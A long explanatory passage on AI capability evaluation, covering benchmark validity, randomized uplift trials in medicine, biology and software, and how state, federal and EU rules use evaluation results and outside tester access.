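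When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, in which case the same index score could mean different things for different companies' models.

METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) says it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. Outsiders can't settle this from the published evidence. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

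A more general weakness of the argument from scores that rise together is that nearly all of these tests cover verifiable tasks, meaning tasks where a program can check the result. Developers can use the same kind of check to train models by reinforcement learning, so models can improve most easily at the work that benchmarks measure. Scores on fifteen verifiable tests could all rise while a model got no better at open-ended work, such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or takes years to confirm.

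Even a real gain in ability may take a long time to show in practice. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take seriously the idea that AI could transform society, but they expect the pace to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by how quickly capabilities improve.

METR's November update has some direct evidence on open-ended work, because Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The first result is hard to judge without knowing how many human proposals the same staff would have found useful. Newsroom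 America reports that Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

These results show a gap between verifiable and open-ended work at one point in time, but the evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker. In METR's maintainer study, which has measurements over time, acceptance by maintainers improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores did, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects acceptance improved faster than test scores.

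OpenAI's figures don't fit neatly with the distinction either. Agents succeeded only 25% of the time on serving code, even though engineers can test whether its output is right and time how fast it runs. They succeeded 79% of the time at watching a training run for problems, which seems to take more judgment. Perhaps serving code has to fit into a large existing system with many unwritten requirements. Knowing that a program can check a task isn't enough to predict whether an agent will do it well.

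Test writers are trying to cover more of what real work involves. A member of OpenAI's evaluation team told Latent Space that the company was looking for coding tests that include open-ended design decisions, consider maintainability and use human experts as reviewers. Such tests will cost more to run, and the reviewers will disagree, as METR's maintainers did with decisions their own projects had made.

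### Judging a claim about real work

Suppose a vendor tells the billing firm that its agent "solves 80% of real software problems", based on a benchmark built from open-source bug reports. The firm can check the claim in three steps.

1. **Describe the use.** Write down what the agent will receive, what tools and budget it will have, who will check its work and what counts as success.
2. **List the differences from the test.** For each one, decide whether it makes the score too high or too low as a forecast.
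3. **Measure some real work.** Choose a measurement that covers the differences most likely to matter.

For the billing firm, the second step might look like this:

| Difference between the test and the firm's work | The score is probably |
|---|---|
| Customers describe problems vaguely | Too high |
| Programmers must be able to maintain the code | Too high |
| The model may have seen the test's answers in training | Too high |
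| Some of the test's checks reject correct repairs | Too low |
| A programmer can correct the agent and let it try again | Too low |
| The firm uses a different scaffold and token budget | Too high or too low |
| A few mistakes could be very expensive | No guide to the cost |

The firm shouldn't count the rows and assume they cancel out, because one difference may outweigh all the others. A safety team would make the same kind of list but look most closely at the rows where the score could be too low. Its field measurement might be a supervised, authorized attack on a defended network that wasn't built for the test.

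To make its own measurement, the firm could give the agent the original requests from 60 recent jobs, exactly as they arrived. It would then mix the agent's patches with some written by humans and give them to programmers who don't know which are which. The programmers would accept or reject each patch and record how long they spend reading and repairing it. If they accept 33 of the agent's 60 patches, its acceptance rate is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 68%. The recorded times would show whether the rejected patches were still worth having.

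Sixty jobs are far too few to measure rare errors. Even if none of them causes a disaster, the true disaster rate could still be almost 5%. If the agent saves $100 per job and a disaster loses $30,000, the agent saves money overall only if it causes fewer than one disaster per 300 jobs. The firm would need about 900 jobs without a disaster to be reasonably sure that the rate was that low. It would do better to keep backups and deny the agent permission to delete records, so that a mistake costs much less than $30,000.

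## Measuring how much a model helps a person

The billing firm can judge an agent that works alone by the patches it produces. When people use a model as an aid, the relevant measure is uplift, or how much better they do with it than without it. A safety team also needs to know the uplift, because a chatbot might help a beginner do something dangerous that they could not do with a search engine.

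In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues complained that there were no common standards for measuring how much a model helps a person, and a year later there were still none. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines and points out that organisations don't agree on what "uplift" means. The research institute RAND uses it for any improvement in people's performance that comes from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute uses it for help in causing harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another, a comparison that involves no people.

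### Designing a trial

To find out whether its model helps beginners fix a blank gel, the company first has to recruit people like the ones it is worried about. Biology graduates would probably find the fault with or without the model, so a trial on them could miss a large effect on beginners.

The comparison group should have everything a beginner would use without the model, such as search engines, textbooks and videos. The other group gets all of that plus the model. The company has to block AI tools for the comparison group, including the AI summaries in search results, and ask afterward whether anyone used them anyway.

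A random draw determines who joins which group. If people could choose, the most enthusiastic and experienced AI users would pick the group with the model, and the company couldn't separate their skill from the model's help.

The outcome should be a result produced at the bench, such as a gel with visible bands, and the person judging it shouldn't know which group the student was in. A written quiz would partly measure whether students can copy an answer from a screen. The trial also has to last long enough for slow workers to finish and for newcomers to learn to use a chatbot. If it lasts for weeks, the company should keep the same version of the model throughout, or it won't know which version it tested.

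*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on harmful uplift, proposes adding a third condition in which the model does the task alone. This would show whether people contribute anything or just pass on the model's answer. A chatbot can't run a gel, so here the company could only give it a written version of the problem.

The last decision is how many people to recruit, and it depends heavily on how often they succeed. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the success rates without and with the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company needs about

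7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people in each group. If the model doubles the success rate from 40% to 80%, 20 people per group are enough. If it doubles the rate from 5% to 10%, the company needs about 430 per group, and from 1% to 2% about 2,300. With 75 people per group, rates of 5% and 10% would produce about four successes against seven or eight, and luck could easily reverse that.

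Studies of how much models help people with dangerous tasks are usually far smaller than this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory studies from 2025 with eight and ten participants. Four of the nine evaluations in Vaccaro and colleagues' own table give no sample size.

### Marginal risk

The California report advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with earlier technology such as search engines. If 60% of the students with the model fix their gels and 50% of those without it do, the model has added ten percentage points to the success rate, even if every successful student who used it attributes their success entirely to the model.

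Vaccaro and colleagues propose *U* = *HAI*/*H* as the main measure, where *HAI* is how well people do with the model and *H* is how well they do without it. For the gels, *U* is 1.2. A ratio makes it easier to compare studies that score their tasks differently, but it can mislead when success is rare. A rise from 1% to 5% gives a *U* of 5, while a rise from 20% to 60% gives a *U* of 3 but adds ten times as many successful people. Evaluators should publish both rates as well as the ratio.

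If nobody succeeds without the model, *U* is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. A small trial can produce this warning too easily. If 2% of people could do the task unaided, a comparison group of 30 would have a 55% chance of containing no successes, and a single success in the group using the model would then make *U* infinite.

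Choosing what to compare the model with is also getting harder. Comparing it with the internet without AI shows how much chatbots as a whole have changed the risk. A company deciding whether to release one more model might reasonably compare it with the models anyone can already download. But if every company compares its new model only with the last one, nobody notices the total increase. Five releases that each raise the success rate by 30% would together nearly quadruple it.

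### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because every developer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between developers mattered much less, so a small group could produce a usable result.

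For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers predicted an average of 76 minutes with it. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted about 61 or 62 minutes. The measured time was 119 minutes, with a 95% interval from 102 to 139. After the trial, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

In the raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the developers' own forecasts suggest those tasks happened to be slightly harder, and correcting for this reduces the slowdown to 19%. The developers also reported their own times, although the researchers could check many of them against screen recordings.

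The recordings show developers spending less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. In METR's separate test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, patches passed the automatic checks but still needed repair, which suggests one reason a benchmark score would have misled a buyer here. Even a perfect benchmark would only measure what the model can do, and a person who already knows the code well may gain nothing from a model that can do the same work. Becker and colleagues found larger slowdowns on tasks the developers knew better, and warn that AI could still speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code.

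METR repeated the study from August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR doesn't trust either figure, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one described avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than it measured.

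METR is considering other designs. It could set the tasks itself, or pay more for shorter and stricter experiments. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none, which would stop them holding back particular tasks but might discourage even more people from joining.

Asking people is much cheaper than running a trial, but the first trial is a good reason to be careful with their answers. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent told METR that AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how METR asked. Speed and value can differ because people who do a task five times as fast gain little if they would otherwise have skipped it. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than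 any other group.

### Patients who didn't get the model's answer

In the medical trial, the models did very well on their own. For the Oxford-led study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Each person read up to two invented cases, named the medical conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each was randomly assigned to use either one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website.

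Given the full text of the cases, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The comparison group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and named a relevant condition significantly more often.

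The conversations show where correct answers were lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of them, compared with 95% when working alone, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. People then left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because people had to choose among an average of 2.21 suggested conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. The models were also sometimes inconsistent. When two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

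Some of the drop may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and people named 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that named more had more chances to be right. But the scoring can't explain why people with chatbots did no better than people without them.

Models' scores on medical exam questions were a poor guide to how well people did with their help. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions on the same medical conditions and found that models could score above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of the people using them gave correct answers. Exam questions supply the relevant facts, which patients have to pick out for themselves. The researchers also replaced the people with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results in particular cases were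 unrelated to those of real people.

The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. The trial is good evidence that a model's medical knowledge can fail to reach the user, but weaker evidence about how often this happens when people ask about their own symptoms.

### Novices in a laboratory

The company's gel trial would be a small version of a trial held in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to have both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models'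 usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. This difference is suggestive but could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish. After seeing the results, the team added an analysis that combined all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

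The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. Hong and colleagues report that this group forecast rates of 12% and 27%, also much too high. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

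We therefore can't conclude that the models gave no help. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a safety claim needs more than the absence of a significant difference, and that evaluators should show that the effect is smaller than the smallest one that would worry them, for example a fivefold increase. By that standard the laboratory trial is more reassuring than its low power suggests, because the 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, well below a fivefold increase. The interval does include a doubling, so someone who considers a doubling dangerous would need a much larger trial.

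The models helped far less than their benchmark scores had suggested. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, and that a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills are also hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells.

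*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reanalysed the transcripts and found that the models had also often given incorrect advice. Better models can give better advice, though they can't directly give a novice hands-on skill. The paper also found that the 2026 models give more accurate advice, so the 2025 result probably understates how much help a novice could get now.

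Models of the same generation helped novices a great deal on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and programming tasks and found that access to models made them 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so some of the gain may have come from novices passing on the models' answers. Only ten people did the written questions, and they alternated between having AI and not having it rather than being randomly assigned.

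A larger trial found a clear benefit in ordinary computer work. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave a random subset of 673 German IT apprentices access to AI. Access raised their performance on tasks beyond their training by 26 to 31 percentage points. The apprentices knew much less about the work than METR's developers did and used newer tools, and both differences favour AI. Neither trial can show which difference mattered more.

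### Whether trials can keep up

The main objection to trials is that their results come out after people have stopped using the models tested. The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had replaced all three chatbots with stronger ones. A company can't delay every release for a year to run a trial with novices. METR adds that trials may become more expensive as models improve, because researchers have to pay people to do the work without AI, which takes longer.

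Vaccaro and colleagues accept that large trials can't be repeated for every model, so they propose using the trials they do run to calibrate cheaper tests. They would fit a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, apply it to each new model, and run another trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift crosses a threshold.

This plan is sensible, but there isn't enough data to carry it out. The evaluations in their table use different tasks, scores and comparison groups, so they provide little usable data for a regression. The medical trial also shows that exam scores, the obvious benchmark, may predict very little. This gives health services a reason not to rely on them, but the trial doesn't provide a better test.

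Researchers also can't ethically ask people to carry out dangerous tasks, so they have to use safe stand-ins. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. They recommend a correlation of at least 0.25, which is a low threshold, because at that level uplift on one task accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on another.

Reusing a trial's transcripts looks more promising in the short term. They record what beginners asked and where they got stuck, so a company can put the same questions to a new model in days and have experts grade its advice. This method doesn't test whether a beginner would follow the advice successfully, but it is closer to real use than a quiz written by experts.

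Researchers also disagree about what a trial should prove. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would accept a new effect only if chance alone would produce such a large difference in fewer than one in 200 trials. Vaccaro and colleagues would set the threshold at one in 20 and ask for enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect that matters, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal statistical tests for these studies and recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do. Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument for decisions about safeguards, because the one-in-200 threshold would let a safety team dismiss fairly strong signs of danger. That threshold suits a company that wants to advertise a benefit.

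For the blank gel, the company could start with 40 beginners and one afternoon, which would probably be enough to detect a rise from 40% to 80%. It could then ask each later model the beginners' questions and recruit new beginners when the answers had clearly improved.

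## Basing law and policy on evaluation results

A company can repeat a small trial with each new model and change its mind within weeks. Legislatures move more slowly, so a law that names a particular test may still be in force years after the best models have saturated that test. Bommasani and colleagues, who had called the available tests immature, advised California on this problem in June 2025. Most of their advice is about getting better evidence and letting outsiders check it, and they didn't recommend basing much on current scores.

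### What the working group recommended

The group wanted developers to publish how they tested a model before release as well as what they found. For outside tests, readers should learn how long the testers had, how much access they had to the model, whether the developer paid them and what they weren't allowed to disclose. A finding of "no serious hacking ability" is much stronger evidence if testers spent two months with a version trained not to refuse than if they spent five days with the public chatbot.

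A legal safe harbour would protect independent evaluators. Companies' terms of service often prohibit the probing that safety research requires, so a researcher who shows that a chatbot will help with a crime risks a ban or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection like that given to good-faith security researchers. Employees need protection too, because they may be the only people who know that a company skipped a test its own policy required. Skipping the test may not be illegal, and many whistleblower protections cover only reports of lawbreaking.

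After release, the state would collect reports of harm, as governments already do for aircraft incidents and reactions to vaccines. Developers would have to report serious events on a narrow list, which the state could widen later, and users could report voluntarily. Such reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor measure of risk. Forty reports of fraud committed with a model don't show how many people used it or how many of the frauds would have happened without it. Many events can also go unreported where reporting is mandatory, as with some vaccine reactions.

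Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it did enough testing before release and published a summary. This fits badly with the rest of the advice, because if tests poorly predict what happens in use, reports of harm are most valuable for the models that passed the tests.

### Four ways to set a threshold

A legal threshold is a simple rule that gives extra duties to whoever exceeds a fixed value. Bommasani and colleagues list four things a threshold could measure: the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself, or its impact on the world. They recommend choosing the measure based on the law's purpose. Revenue is a sensible measure if the aim is to spare startups, and a test of the model's hacking ability is better if the aim is to prevent cyberattacks.

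They then consider when the quantity can be known, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The table applies these criteria to one example of each kind of threshold.

| Threshold based on | Example | When the developer knows | Ease of measurement | Whether outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Annual revenue | Before training | Easy | Usually, from accounts |
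| Cost | Computing used in training | Roughly, before training | Fairly standard methods exist | With records from whoever runs the chips |
| Model | Score on a hacking test | After training | Little agreement on method | With the tasks and enough access |
| Impact | Number of business users | After release | Hard for downloadable models | Partly, from companies that host the model |

The group advises against basing thresholds on general measures of company size. Such a threshold might miss a small company that builds an influential model, as DeepSeek did, and cover a huge retailer that is only experimenting with AI.

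Training compute is the most common measure in existing policy. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. The main attraction of this measure is that developers can estimate it before training starts. But the link between training compute and danger is loose and changes over time. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, well below the US threshold. A training threshold also leaves out the compute a model uses while working on a task. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute is best used, if at all, as a quick first filter to find models that deserve a closer look.

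They call thresholds based on risk evaluations and observed impact promising because these come closest to what a safety law is meant to address. They leave open which evaluations are trustworthy enough, but suggest that testing by the US and UK government institutes and the companies' own safety frameworks might offer guidance.

Their point that outsiders can reproduce an evaluation is also weaker than it sounds, because reproducing a result can expose a false report or a careless run but can't show that the test measures the right thing. If an answer key is wrong, for example, an outsider who repeats the test will get the same wrong score.

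### A hacking threshold under the three criteria

Suppose a state law applies to any model that can complete at least half of 100 secret hacking tasks, each of which takes an expert about a day. The law requires the model's developer to check users' identities and protect the model's weights from theft.

A test result comes early enough to trigger identity checks, which can start on the day of release. It comes too late to trigger the duty to protect the model's weights, because thieves could steal them during training, before anyone has run the test. That duty needs a trigger that the developer knows about earlier, such as training compute. The result also isn't final, because someone may publish a better scaffold the following month.

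Measurement is harder, because the law, or an agency acting under it, has to specify the token budget, the scaffold, and how to treat refusals, cheating and faulty tasks. Chance also affects scores, so a model with a true success rate of 56% would score below 50% on about one test in ten. A developer that runs the test itself also has a reason to do it badly, since a weak scaffold or a small token budget could keep the model below the threshold. The law would then impose duties on companies that test well and exempt careless ones.

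Outsiders can check the score only if they have the tasks, the computing power and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Publishing the tasks would let anyone check it, but the tasks would soon end up in training data. It would be better to let a government laboratory or an approved evaluator hold them. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning against letting companies decide whether a rule applies to them, since many may conclude that it doesn't.

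A better version of the law would use two thresholds, one for training compute and one for the evaluation score. Any developer planning to exceed the compute threshold would notify the state, protect the weights from the start and submit the model to an approved evaluator. Identity checks would then be compulsory unless the whole 95% confidence interval for the score lay below 50%, which on 100 independent tasks means a score of 40 or less. Each year the agency could replace tasks and raise the token budget, and it would publish its reasons. It would also need a way to require evaluation of a model trained with less compute than the threshold. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision, which lets a scientific panel alert regulators to risky models that don't meet any numerical threshold.

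Anyone who can change a threshold can also weaken it. Anthropic updated two of its own thresholds, for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, between its risk reports of February and August 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's complaint that the company's revised safety policy dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Technical changes may well need to be quick, but the organisation that a threshold restricts shouldn't be the only one able to change it.

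### Asking for more of an immature method

Evaluation is still immature, but Bommasani and colleagues argue that weak evidence is a reason for policies that generate better evidence. A rule that makes developers disclose their methods is useful even when current tests are poor, because other researchers can then find out which ones are poor and why. The group also argues that outsiders are more numerous, more varied in background and more independent than a company's own staff.

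This answer works well when the aim is to find problems, since even a crude test can expose one, but much less well when the aim is to show that a model is safe. Bommasani and colleagues warn that people may read test results as safety assurances, but they also suggest that companies could reduce their liability by showing, with outside verification, that they follow best practice. With today's tests, a company could gain legal protection without showing much about whether its model is safe.

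The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, supported the March 2025 draft but wanted more detail. It argued that a summary calling a model's risk "medium" is of little use, because the science is too young for outsiders to assume that a company's tests are sound, even when the company acts in good faith. CDT said independent experts need enough information to repeat the tests. It pointed out that Epoch AI's score for OpenAI's o3-mini on FrontierMath had differed substantially from OpenAI's own.

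CDT also objected that the draft left out third-party testing before release, and asked the group to consider how to encourage it. The final version calls for developers to disclose the conditions of such tests. But its proposed safe harbour would mainly help people who study models that are already public, and a developer could still refuse to give outside testers access before release.

Companies usually publish test results with a major release, but they also make many small updates, so CDT's comments suggested updating disclosures at regular intervals too. If each of ten updates raised a model's success rate on hacking tasks by three percentage points, none might seem worth a new report, yet the total would be 30 points.

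Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reaches a conclusion close to the working group's about the risk of losing control of AI. She thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. She argues that outside investigators should first produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that competitors can copy what works and scientists can judge whether the investigators are any good. Cotra has an interest in the matter because she works at METR, which does such investigations, but her proposal would also make METR's own mistakes easier to find.

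### What later rules require of evaluations

California adopted much of the advice when it passed SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue threshold keeps the law from relying on compute alone, but it brings back the problem the group had raised about company size, since a small company with a very capable model would escape most of the duties.

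SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. It doesn't set a score that any model must stay below. When developers release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. The working group also wanted developers to disclose how much time the evaluators had and whether anyone paid them, which the law doesn't specifically require. The law protects whistleblowers but has no safe harbour for outside researchers.

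New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

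An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company ran the tests it committed to in its framework. But an auditor may be no better placed than the company to answer the scientific question of whether those tests would have detected a dangerous ability. The delay until 2028 leaves some time to develop standards for judging this.

Europe has gone furthest in regulating the quality of the tests. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risk, signatories promise evaluations whose conclusions are sound within the test, hold outside it and can be reproduced. Elicitation must at least match what realistic misusers could manage, and the tools and scaffolds must match the expected use. The code lists extra computing, scaffolding and fine-tuning as ways to avoid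 underestimating a model's abilities. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

| Rule | What it requires of evaluations | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published framework, summaries of results, extent of outside involvement | How good the tests must be |
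| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety framework | How good the tests must be |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | How auditors will judge whether a test is valid |
| EU code of practice | Sound and reproducible tests, strong elicitation, usually outside evaluators | What counts as "appropriate" access |

Terms such as "state of the art" let the EU's requirements rise as methods improve, so the Commission doesn't have to rewrite the code for every new technique. But a company and a regulator can disagree about what qualifies. A fixed token budget would be easier to enforce but could be out of date within a year.

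### Federal testing and the bills in Congress

The US government tests frontier models under a voluntary framework that an executive order called for in June 2026. Companies may give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework has become one in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and didn't allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

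In early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Some secrecy makes sense, since publishing hacking tasks would spoil them as tests. But if outsiders don't know what the government tests for or what result would block a release, they can't tell whether its decisions follow from the evidence, and developers can't prepare for that threshold.

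Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI as of 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
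- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Anthropic also shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft leaked. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that was stronger in some ways, weaker in others, and would have overridden a good deal of state law.

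Compulsory approval would depend on evaluations far more heavily than SB 53 does. Under a disclosure law, a poor test gives the public a misleading number, which other researchers can challenge. If the government uses the same test to decide on approval, it may block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

### How much outside testers get to see

The quality of an outside test depends partly on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths:

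- **Black-box access** lets testers send prompts and read the output. It can include the model's written reasoning, or a version that doesn't refuse.
- **Grey-box access** adds fine-tuning on the testers' own data, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, and a limited view of its internal activations.
- **White-box access** lets testers examine and change the internals and choose how fine-tuning adjusts the model.

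Deeper access matters for elicitation because testers with only black-box access can't use fine-tuning. Token probabilities also make rare answers easier to find. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 3% of the time. A tester who asks thirty times has a 40% chance of never seeing it, while one who can read the probabilities sees the 3% immediately. This works less well for long answers, which a model can word in many different ways.

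Charnock and colleagues also consider what developers tell testers about the training data, the safeguards and the developers' own results. They define three levels by depth of access and amount of information, and match these to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU code. They equate black-box access with minimal information to current "best practice", grey-box access with substantial information to "the state of the art", and white-box access with comprehensive information to "more innovative". This is their own interpretation, so a regulator might match the levels to the standards differently.

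The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but testers have often had less. In 2025, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but seldom enough to build a scaffold for a new model or repeat a test that went wrong.

Developers have some good reasons for restricting access. Testers who can fine-tune a model may learn how to defeat its safeguards, and token probabilities can reveal details of its design. Longer tests take up staff time and may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during those 20 days, so the testers examine a different version from the one it releases. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the security risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving testers temporary accounts,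 as other industries do with auditors, but they don't estimate the cost.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that outside access still depends largely on the developer's discretion. The US and UK government institutes have had deeper access in some cases, as have METR and Apollo Research in pilot projects. But developers with this discretion can stop inviting testers who find problems.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

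METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much the terms can vary. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR couldn't establish a bound. Based on trends and a little information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model was roughly on trend and probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

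For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR (2026) had the same time with Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. Ten business days is more than the week other testers got in 2025, but half of what the EU code calls for. METR was unpaid under both agreements, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these terms, as the California group had recommended.

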